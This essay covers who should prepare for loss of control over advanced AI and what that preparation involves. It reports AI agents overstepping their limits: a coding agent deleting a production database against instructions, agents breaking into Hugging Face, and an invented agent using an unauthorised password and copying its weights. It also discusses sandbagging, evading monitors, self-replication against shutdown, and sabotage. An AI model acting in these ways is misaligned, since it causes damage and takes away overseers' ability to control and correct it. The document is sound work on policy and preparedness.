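# Who should prepare for loss of control over advanced AI, and what preparation involves

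## What preparing for loss of control means

Loss of control over advanced AI is an emergency in which AI systems are no longer under anyone's control. Preparing for it means working in advance so that people can notice it early, stop it sooner and limit the damage. Writers on the subject disagree about what this work involves and whether governments or the researchers and companies that build AI should do it.

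Who should prepare for loss of control and what preparation involves can't be answered well separately, because each task requires knowledge, powers or money that only some parties have. Reading a misbehaving model's activity records requires access that its developer has but a ministry usually lacks. Forcing a hosting company to switch off its machines requires legal power, which no developer has. Keeping hospitals open while the networks are down requires public money and staff. Listing the tasks therefore helps identify who must do them, and anyone who proposes giving the whole job to one party has to explain how that party would get what it lacks.

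### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. The report sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people slowly hand over so many decisions that their oversight means little.

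Other definitions differ in what counts as loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) of the research institute RAND emphasize oversight in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. In their definition, humans fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

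Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition, as an example from Stix and colleagues shows. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts under the EU Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It does not count under the International AI Safety Report, because regaining control was simple. Whether it counts under RAND's definition is unclear, because oversight failed but the loss of one firm's database is hard to describe as a potential catastrophe.

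Definitions of loss of control differ on whether control must be impossible to regain. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues complained that this left open whether a case would qualify if recovery were very hard but feasible. Under the 2026 edition, such a case qualifies if regaining control would be extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase and its ambiguity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code gives reversibility less weight, listing "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the contributing traits of a systemic risk, not the essential ones. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the loosest readings of the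 term cover even a chatbot that slips past one of its own guardrails.

Definitions also differ on whose control is lost. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They would count it as loss of control even if the owner of the data centre could still cut the power with little harm or expense. Bengio and colleagues would not, because somebody still has control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think the confusion goes deeper, since most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they add that it comes in levels and always belongs to a particular party. This is useful for planners because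 a government would want to know that a developer has lost control well before everyone else loses it too.

The 2026 wording is still the most useful for emergency planning because it identifies the events that ordinary management cannot handle. A control failure is a less severe event, such as the wiped database, in which an AI system acts against its instructions or limits but people can still stop it with moderate effort and losses. Control failures matter to preparation mainly because people can learn from them while the harm is limited.

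### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement over definitions by proposing a scale. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios described in causal detail, either as a series of events leading to the outcome or as a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the 2025 International AI Safety Report's, the Singapore Consensus's, or the one in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They then tried to estimate the cost of each outcome in money, either by matching it to an existing estimate or by making a rough calculation of their own. They could do so for only 12 scenarios. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are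 a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

The authors placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which means both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. From the plot they read off three degrees:

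- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. This threshold comes from a 2011 risk assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

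The plot carries less information than its two axes suggest. The paper lacks separate data on persistence, so it uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, and every point falls on the diagonal. The plot therefore can't show that an event did enormous harm but ended in an hour. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so none of them counts as a deviation, and the examples in that band have to come from real mishaps. The paper presents the boundaries between bands as aids to intuition, not as exact lines.

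Even so, it helps to treat severity and persistence separately because they call for different work. Backups and spare capacity reduce severity, while the ability to cut a system off quickly reduces persistence. Grading loss of control is also useful because, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states in its published summary, people who treat all degrees of it alike risk overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

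### Preparation, prevention and resilience

Prevention makes a loss-of-control emergency less likely, for example through safer training methods or a decision not to let a model run a power grid. Preparation means planning for the possibility that prevention fails. Resilience is society's capacity to keep essential services running during an emergency and to recover afterwards, and much of it would be just as useful in a flood or an ordinary blackout.

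Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, criticizes the literature for dealing almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. He bases his framework on the two halves of the 2026 definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a response plan. If it would be impossible, no response plan can help, and only measures already in place could have made a difference. He therefore recommends measures such as human-operated physical shutdown controls at energy facilities, which might make regaining control very costly rather than impossible. It is uncertain whether they would work against a system far more capable than its opponents, and nobody can test this directly.

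The categories overlap. Restricting what an agent can access makes an emergency less likely, and also smaller if one happens. A rough test of whether a measure counts as preparation is whether it would still be useful once the system is out of control. A telephone list of people authorised to disconnect a data centre passes this test, while a better training method mostly does not.

### One incident from start to finish

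Suppose a logistics company sets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to clear a backlog over a weekend. The agent runs on its developer's machines. It comes across a password it has no permission to use, and uses it to start working on computers belonging to a university and a hosting firm abroad. This case is invented, but OpenAI's agents did break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

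Gruetzemacher divides the response to such an event into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat (which he calls threat neutralization) and recovery. The sequence follows a standard guide to computer-security incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ends with a review.

Detection might begin when a technician at the hosting firm notices heavy computing use on a Sunday by a customer that is normally idle that day. Meanwhile, the developer's monitoring may show an agent straying from its task. Unless someone has decided beforehand what should be reported and to whom, the technician and the developer may not connect these signs until Monday.

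Then someone has to verify what is happening. The cause could be a thief with a stolen password, a software fault or an agent acting outside its limits, and each calls for a different response. The developer can match the activity to a particular model, and the university and the hosting firm can show what ran on their computers. But verification takes time, and an AI system may act faster than people can decide. Gruetzemacher therefore wants response measures that still work when detection and verification go badly.

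Containment means cutting the agent off from the computers, networks and permissions it needs to act. The developer stops the agent, the logistics company cancels its passwords, and the university isolates the affected machines. If the hosting firm does not respond, the developer cannot compel it to do anything, but an authority in the firm's country may be able to. In more serious cases, containment may include shutting down networks or power supplies.

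The agent may also have left something behind, such as a small program that restarts it at a set time. Removing the threat means finding and deleting such remnants before anyone reconnects the machines. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment too early puts people back in the situation they faced before containment.

During recovery, the university restores its records if it kept backups, and those who suffered losses try to establish who pays. The review covers what went wrong, who knew about it and when, and what has to change. Companies that have signed the EU Code must give the European authorities a root-cause analysis after a serious incident.

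The incident described so far is a control failure that lasts a weekend and has moderate costs. Suppose the agent has also copied the model's weights, the trained parameters that make the model what it is, onto computers that nobody can identify. The developer can then shut down only its own copy. If finding the others means disconnecting networks in several countries, the event is a loss of control, and most of the remaining work falls to governments instead of the company.

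### The parties

Academic researchers study how models fail and design tests for those failures. They have expertise and are free to publish, but they don't run any of the systems in question, and their experiments take place in artificial settings. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed rated highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

Developers train the most capable models. As long as a model runs on computers they control, they also operate it, so they have the records and can shut it down. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy operates that copy. The developer cannot recall it.

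Independent evaluators test models they did not build. Under the EU Code, an "independent external" party has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. Evaluators still depend on the developer for access, because it largely decides how far they can look into its model. Apollo Research, an evaluator, has argued that evaluators need deeper access.

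The companies that deploy AI, like the logistics firm, choose its task, setting and permissions. The near-term measures that Stix and colleagues propose concern these choices, though the companies are easy to overlook in a debate about researchers and governments.

Governments can make rules, compel firms, spend public money and deal with other states. Many also have specialist AI institutes, whose powers vary widely. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports from companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has won praise for its technical staff, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in 2025 that the institute had no regulation to enforce.

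Somani and colleagues spread the work across most of these parties. They ask developers for escalation protocols, regular exercises and rapid containment measures, and they ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise the alarm. Several of their recommendations name more than one party, which is sensible but does not settle who acts when those parties disagree.

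In this debate, "researchers" can mean scientists who study the risks or companies that operate the systems. Scientists have a claim to the job because they understand how models fail. Companies have one because they run the systems, are first on the scene when one misbehaves, and created the danger. The objection to relying on scientists is that a professor cannot switch off a commercial model. A company can, but it may lose revenue by doing so.

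## Why prepare for a catastrophe that may never happen

Preparing for loss of control takes money and attention now, and the emergency may never come. The argument for preparing anyway has four premises:

1. A loss of control would do enormous damage.
2. The probability of one is not negligible.
3. Preparation would avoid some of the damage.
4. Preparation has to begin before anyone has conclusive evidence that it is needed.

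Few people dispute that the damage would be enormous, but how enormous depends on the scenario. In the scenarios for which Stix and colleagues could estimate the damage, it ranges from about $30 billion to human extinction. A plan that helps a great deal at the lower end of that range might be useless at the upper end.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the yearly cost of preparing, L the loss if control fails, r the share of that loss that preparation would avoid, and p the probability of a loss of control in a given year. Preparation then saves p × r × L in an average year. It pays for itself when this is more than C, which happens once p rises above

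p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation costs $1 billion a year and would avoid 20% of a $10 trillion loss. A loss that size is less than a tenth of the world's annual output, so this would be a very bad disaster but not the end of civilisation. Preparation would avoid $2 trillion in damage, so the break-even probability is 0.05% a year. Anyone who thinks the yearly chance of such an event is above one in 2,000 should want to pay for preparation.

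Now suppose the plans are poor and would avoid only 1% of the loss. For the same danger and budget, the break-even probability rises to 1% a year, twenty times as high. The expected benefit of preparing is p × r × L, so overestimating how well preparation works distorts the answer exactly as much as overestimating the probability by the same factor, though public argument is mostly about the probability.

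The formula is crude because it treats losing $10 trillion at once as only ten thousand times as bad as losing $1 billion. A society might reasonably consider it much worse, which would lower the break-even point. The formula also ignores the side effects of preparing, good and bad.

### What is known about the probability

Insurers can price car insurance because similar cars have accidents every day. No loss of control over AI that meets the 2026 definition is on record, and AI systems change so fast that a year without one is little evidence about the next generation of models. Even if the systems stayed the same, a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were 10% a year, there would still be a 59% chance of going five years without one.

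The available numbers are therefore opinions. The largest recent collection is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Its general question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

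These answers vary widely, from 0% to 100% in the 2023 round, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A reader commenting on his post makes the good point that some people who gave low estimates may already assume that governments will step in. Using such estimates as a reason for governments not to step in would be circular.

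The median doesn't seem to depend much on the question's wording. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions, including one with a hundred-year limit, and its *FAQ* reports that all three had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. A bigger worry is that the respondents may be unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend a public discussion of the subject at Harvard.

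Company insiders' estimates from September 2026 are higher but hard to compare. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens this to "this decade", which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control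 "in the very near term".

The break-even formula needs a yearly probability. If one spreads each quartile of the survey evenly over a century, and keeps the cost at $1 billion a year and the loss at $10 trillion, it is possible to work out how effective preparation would have to be:

| Chance over a century | Chance per year | Share of the loss that preparation must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | nearly all of it |
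| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 0.29% | 3.5% |

This is only an illustration. The survey's general question sets no time limit, the risk probably varies from year to year, and respondents were considering something far worse than a $10 trillion loss. The chance of losing at least $10 trillion must be higher than the chance of losing everything, but respondents were not asked how much higher.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some evidence on smaller catastrophes, such as those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. The categories include inequality and environmental harm as well as dangerous capabilities. Because they overlap, MIT Sloan reports, the researchers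 warn against adding the percentages together. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year. At that probability, a $1 billion programme would not pay for itself against a catastrophe that barely met the definition, because if preparation avoided 20% of a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability would be 5% a year.

In 2025 researchers at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They found that this would be immensely difficult, but they could not rule it out. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, is more doubtful about the pathogens. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares building one to assembling Lego without instructions, where a single misplaced piece makes the whole structure collapse.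 Neither the RAND study nor Xing's objection gives a probability, and both concern extinction, which is not the only kind of loss of control worth preparing for.

### Whether preparation would work

There is much less evidence about r. The 272 experts also rated the same risks assuming people adopt pragmatic mitigations. The number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, but all 24 stayed above 5%. These ratings can't supply a value for r, because the mitigations include measures that make a catastrophe less likely as well as measures that limit the damage.

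r also depends on the size of the loss because, as Gruetzemacher points out, no response plan helps once people cannot regain control. An r of 20% might be realistic for a large cyberattack, but it is a mistake to keep that figure when L is the value of all human life. Against extinction, r could be so close to zero that no value of L would justify preparation. The argument for preparation is strongest for bounded loss of control, which people can still contain.

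The value of r will also change as AI improves. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, expect more capable systems to get around human-made defences eventually. An exercise can show whether the people on a telephone list answer at night, but not whether the list would help against a system that is working to defeat it.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

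Waiting for better evidence would let governments and companies spend only on dangers that are real, but the evidence might arrive together with the damage. The 2025 International AI Safety Report called this the evidence dilemma. Officials may pay for measures that prove useless or unnecessary if they act early, or be too late if they wait.

David Collingridge described an older and more general version of the evidence dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for evidence therefore makes it harder to act. A hospital that hands its staff rota to an AI agent can go back to paper after a year, but after ten years it may have nobody who knows how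 to do the rota by hand. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to make this dependence grow faster, since a company or an army that insists on human checks may lose to one that drops them.

How early the work must start depends on how long it takes and how much warning there will be. Suppose that passing a law, hiring staff and rehearsing takes three years, and that unmistakable warning signs would appear six months before the emergency. The work then has to begin at least two and a half years before those signs. Nobody knows how much warning there would be, and forecasts of AI progress are little help. In the 2016 round of AI Impacts' survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2024 round, that date was 2042. They gave 2098 when asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Portfolio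 reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap.

Bengio and colleagues answer the dilemma by arguing that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation." In the invented example, preparing a year too early wastes $1 billion, and being unprepared costs an avoidable $2 trillion. But a ratio of 2,000 to one justifies preparing only if the yearly probability of catastrophe is above one in 2,000. The argument is the break-even calculation with the probability left out, so it can't persuade someone who thinks the probability is negligible or that preparation won't work. It also applies only to cheap preparation. If a measure costs $100 billion a year, perhaps because it delays useful products, the ratio falls to 20 to one and the break-even probability rises to 5% a year.

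Some of the spending on preparation can wait. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can then still agree on the rule. But someone has to notice that AI has reached a milestone, and they warn that tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. Some spending also has to come first, because staff need training before they can carry out a rule that takes effect overnight.

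### Tiny probabilities, present harms and false alarms

One objection is that this reasoning can justify anything. Suppose someone values humanity's entire future at a million times $10 trillion. The break-even probability in the first example then falls to one in two billion a year, which no one can distinguish from zero. The same reasoning would justify spending a billion dollars on any frightening scenario, including one in which preparation backfires because terrorists seize the emergency switches that governments installed to stop a rogue AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments.

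Defenders of preparation can avoid the first part of this objection by not using astronomical losses. If the loss is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.05% a year, which people can discuss sensibly. Khlaaf's point is harder to answer, because the surveyed researchers can't test their estimates of the risk. Even if half of them put it at 10% or more, their agreement doesn't measure it. Researchers can test parts of the story, such as whether AI agents can break into other organisations' computers. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part according to the L.A. Times, showed that they can. But a system that fails a test may still have the ability, so the worry is easier to confirm than to refute, and Khlaaf's complaint keeps some force.

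A second objection is that money, expert staff and legislative time are limited and should go first to harms that are already happening. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from such harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to labour rights. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that people must eventually deal with the danger of highly capable AI, but argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. Surveys of AI researchers lend this some support. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which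 Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

The Brookings argument assumes that the danger is remote, and later developments have weakened that assumption. In July 2025 the article found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at an ordinary technician's level, and concluded that there was still plenty of time. A year later, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes a system that proposes and tests changes to itself, though it adds that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. The Brookings point about limited resources still holds. Bengio and colleagues reply that present and future risks are "not a question of either/or", because they often share mechanisms and solutions. That is true of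 incident reporting and outside audits, but a drill for disconnecting a data centre doesn't help someone denied a job by a biased algorithm.

The third objection is that false alarms damage credibility. Several of the September 2026 warnings gave dates. If 2030 arrives and nothing terrible has happened, many people will conclude that the warnings were nonsense, even though a 10% risk would lead to that outcome nine times out of ten. Belief in the danger already rises and falls with the news. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the pessimists seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the summer's incidents revived it. A ministry that justifies its emergency team with a dated prediction may lose the team when the date passes. Fire brigades avoid this problem because nobody asks them to predict fires, but regular fires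 also justify their budgets, while a loss-of-control team may go decades without an emergency.

### Measures that pay off in many scenarios

The most practical reply to all three objections is to choose measures that would be worth having anyway. Backups, manual ways of running essential services and the ability to cut off infected machines quickly are useful against criminal hackers, software faults and storms. If preparation brings a yearly benefit B in such ordinary emergencies, the formula becomes

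p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

If B is $900 million in the example above, the break-even probability falls from 0.05% to 0.005% a year, and even with r at only 1% it is 0.1%. If B is larger than C, the preparation pays for itself even if no AI system ever escapes control, so sceptics and pessimists could support the same budget without agreeing on how likely an escape is.

There is reason to doubt a very large B, because if a measure saves more than it costs in ordinary years, hospitals and power companies should have bought it already. Where they haven't, the benefit may be smaller than its supporters claim. The benefit may also go to people other than those who would pay, which would be a case for public money.

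This reply also doesn't apply to measures that are useful only against a rogue AI system. Practice at finding unauthorised copies of a model on foreign computers does little to help a hospital in a storm, so its B is close to zero. General measures may also be inadequate against a rogue system, since a backup system designed for storms may fail against an opponent that looks for the backups first. A government that funded only measures that are useful in every scenario would be well equipped for ordinary emergencies but might have nobody who knew how to trace a copied model.

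Specialised measures therefore have to be justified by p and r alone, and whether they can be depends heavily on their price. A small team that practises tracing and disconnecting AI systems might cost $10 million a year. If it avoided 1% of a $10 trillion loss, it would break even at an annual probability of 0.01%, or about 1% over a century. Roughly three-quarters of the surveyed researchers put the risk of something even worse at that level or higher. A programme that cost $1 billion a year and worked no better would need a probability of 1% a year, or 63% over a century, which is far higher than most of those researchers estimated.

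## The case for researchers and developers preparing first

The argument for giving researchers and developers the first duty to prepare for loss of control has four premises:

1. The people who build an AI system learn first what it can do.
2. Safety methods take years to develop and have to exist before anyone needs them.
3. Only the operator can change or stop its system within minutes.
4. Those who can prepare earliest and act fastest ought to prepare first.

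The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, since the other three only describe what builders are able to do. The fourth is plausible. If a strong swimmer is the only person near a drowning child, most people would say she should go in, though they would still think the beach needs a lifeguard. "First" here means first in time, which leaves open who should do most of the work and who should pay for it. Unlike the swimmer, developers created the danger and make money from it, which gives them a further reason to act.

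The argument covers two duties, because "researchers" can mean scientists or companies. Scientists have a duty to work out how AI systems might fail, warn people and look for remedies. Companies, as operators, have a duty to watch their systems, keep people on call and stop a system that misbehaves, even if doing so loses them money.

### Knowledge, lead time and speed

A developer can study a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Governments are poorly placed to catch up. The US government's AI institute receives about $10 million a year, as WSOC-TV reports, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI reliably, so they would put the burden of proof on developers. Each company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence and falsifiable claims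 that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits.

However, even a well-placed company learns first only about the things it looks for. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI admits that its monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which models used tools. (Inference means running a model after training.) Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors.

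The premise about lead time is the best supported of the four. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expects that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and they ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Long lead times are a reason to start early, but they don't establish that researchers and developers should start first. A ministry can fund ten years of research as well as a company can, and may be more willing to wait for results.

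The strongest argument for operators preparing first is speed. Interviewed for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Dan Weld gave the example of Knight Capital, whose automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. An official who first had to find out what the system was doing would have acted too late. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The whole process could take an hour, longer than Knight Capital took to lose its money, but it is hard to see how any outside body could do better. The argument fails for open-weight models, which their makers cannot switch off.

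### What scientists can do without a model of their own

Conn's interviews concerned one of the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017. It calls for planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Bart Selman of Cornell University found this reasonable, but thought a "subcommunity" of researchers should do the planning, not everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed that attention should be proportional to impact. He said it should go where it is most useful, so a smaller risk may deserve more attention than a larger one on which nobody can make progress. The same point applies to r, the share of the loss that preparation would avoid.

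More basically, academic researchers often can't examine the systems they are supposed to worry about. A biologist in 1975 could make the organism in question on her own bench, but a university usually can't afford to train a leading AI model and sees only what the developer offers. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require that external auditors get on-site, "white-box" access (access to a model's internal workings) from the start of development. Until researchers have similar access, they can anticipate failures in general but may miss the one developing inside a particular company. The argument that those who know the most should prepare first therefore applies more to company employees than to academic scientists, who are freest to speak.

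### Asilomar, 1974 to 1976

The usual precedent for scientists preparing first is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The scientists were acting on a possible danger, since nobody had fallen ill. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

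In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The precautions were both physical, ranging from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt even with these precautions, including some with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

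In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, made these recommendations enforceable by issuing guidelines that were in some respects stricter. Institutions that took its money had to set up biosafety committees, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. Private companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills but passed none, and the NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

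Asilomar is a good example of scientists anticipating a danger, but they did not manage it alone. In his 1974 letter, Berg asked the NIH to draw up guidelines. The moratorium only had to last about seven months before the conference, and it covered a short list of experiments. Biologists could do other work in the meantime, whereas training more capable models is an AI developer's main business.

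Differences in funding weaken the comparison further. Most of the biologists lived on public grants, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In a 2008 retrospective in *Nature*, Berg warned that scientists at publicly funded institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

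The small number of parties is an advantage for AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas scores of laboratories could splice DNA. But these companies are closer rivals than the biologists were. A company that waits might lose its customers and investors, a more serious loss than a biologist's losing a discovery to a colleague. Competition law also limits what companies may agree among themselves, a constraint the people at Asilomar did not face.

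### A safety framework, step by step

In AI, safety frameworks are the closest equivalent to Asilomar's graded precautions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The safety posts that OpenAI listed up to 9 November don't include a replacement, so the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is still the one to examine.

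OpenAI begins by choosing which dangers to track. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The least costly catastrophe in Stix and colleagues' estimates, at about $30 billion, would fall well short of this definition, though OpenAI also has safeguards against lesser harms.

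Each category has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out whole operations by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

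OpenAI tests for these capabilities during development and before release. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company must protect it against theft, guard against misuse before releasing it externally, and guard against misaligned behaviour before using it on a large scale within the company. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

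The last step is the decision, which OpenAI can make without outside approval. A Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the rule for Critical because it had preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused a good deal of work but let some Astra training and testing continue under stricter security. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model. This may have followed the framework, which allows work to resume once the right safeguards are in place. But OpenAI wrote the standard after a model seemed to require it, and then decided for itself whether its model met that standard.

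### Where loss of control fits

OpenAI has no tracked category for loss of control as a whole. Self-improvement comes closest, because AI research could suddenly accelerate beyond the company's ability to oversee it. Most of the abilities an escaping system would need are in a second list of "research categories", which carry lighter obligations. These include the abilities to work for long periods without direction, deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards, and self-replicate while resisting shutdown. OpenAI considers the threat models for some of these still immature.

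This is an honest reason, but it means OpenAI will track a danger only if it can be measured, and measurements are hardest to trust when a system may be hiding what it can do. The framework partly addresses this problem. Once a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment, and those safeguards must withstand any tendency to undermine them that OpenAI's tests have found in the model.

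In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes a level at which a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company proposes automated monitoring, for instance of the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. For models that can defeat such monitoring, it has no finished safeguard and proposes further research.

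Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company treats loss of control largely as a risk of sabotage. In published risk reports, it assesses whether a model that its staff rely on, with wide access to sensitive systems and some ability to act covertly, could misuse that position and make a later catastrophe more likely. This assessment suits an AI system that already works inside the company better than a test of hacking ability would, though a report obliges the company to explain itself, not necessarily to stop.

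### Promises that change

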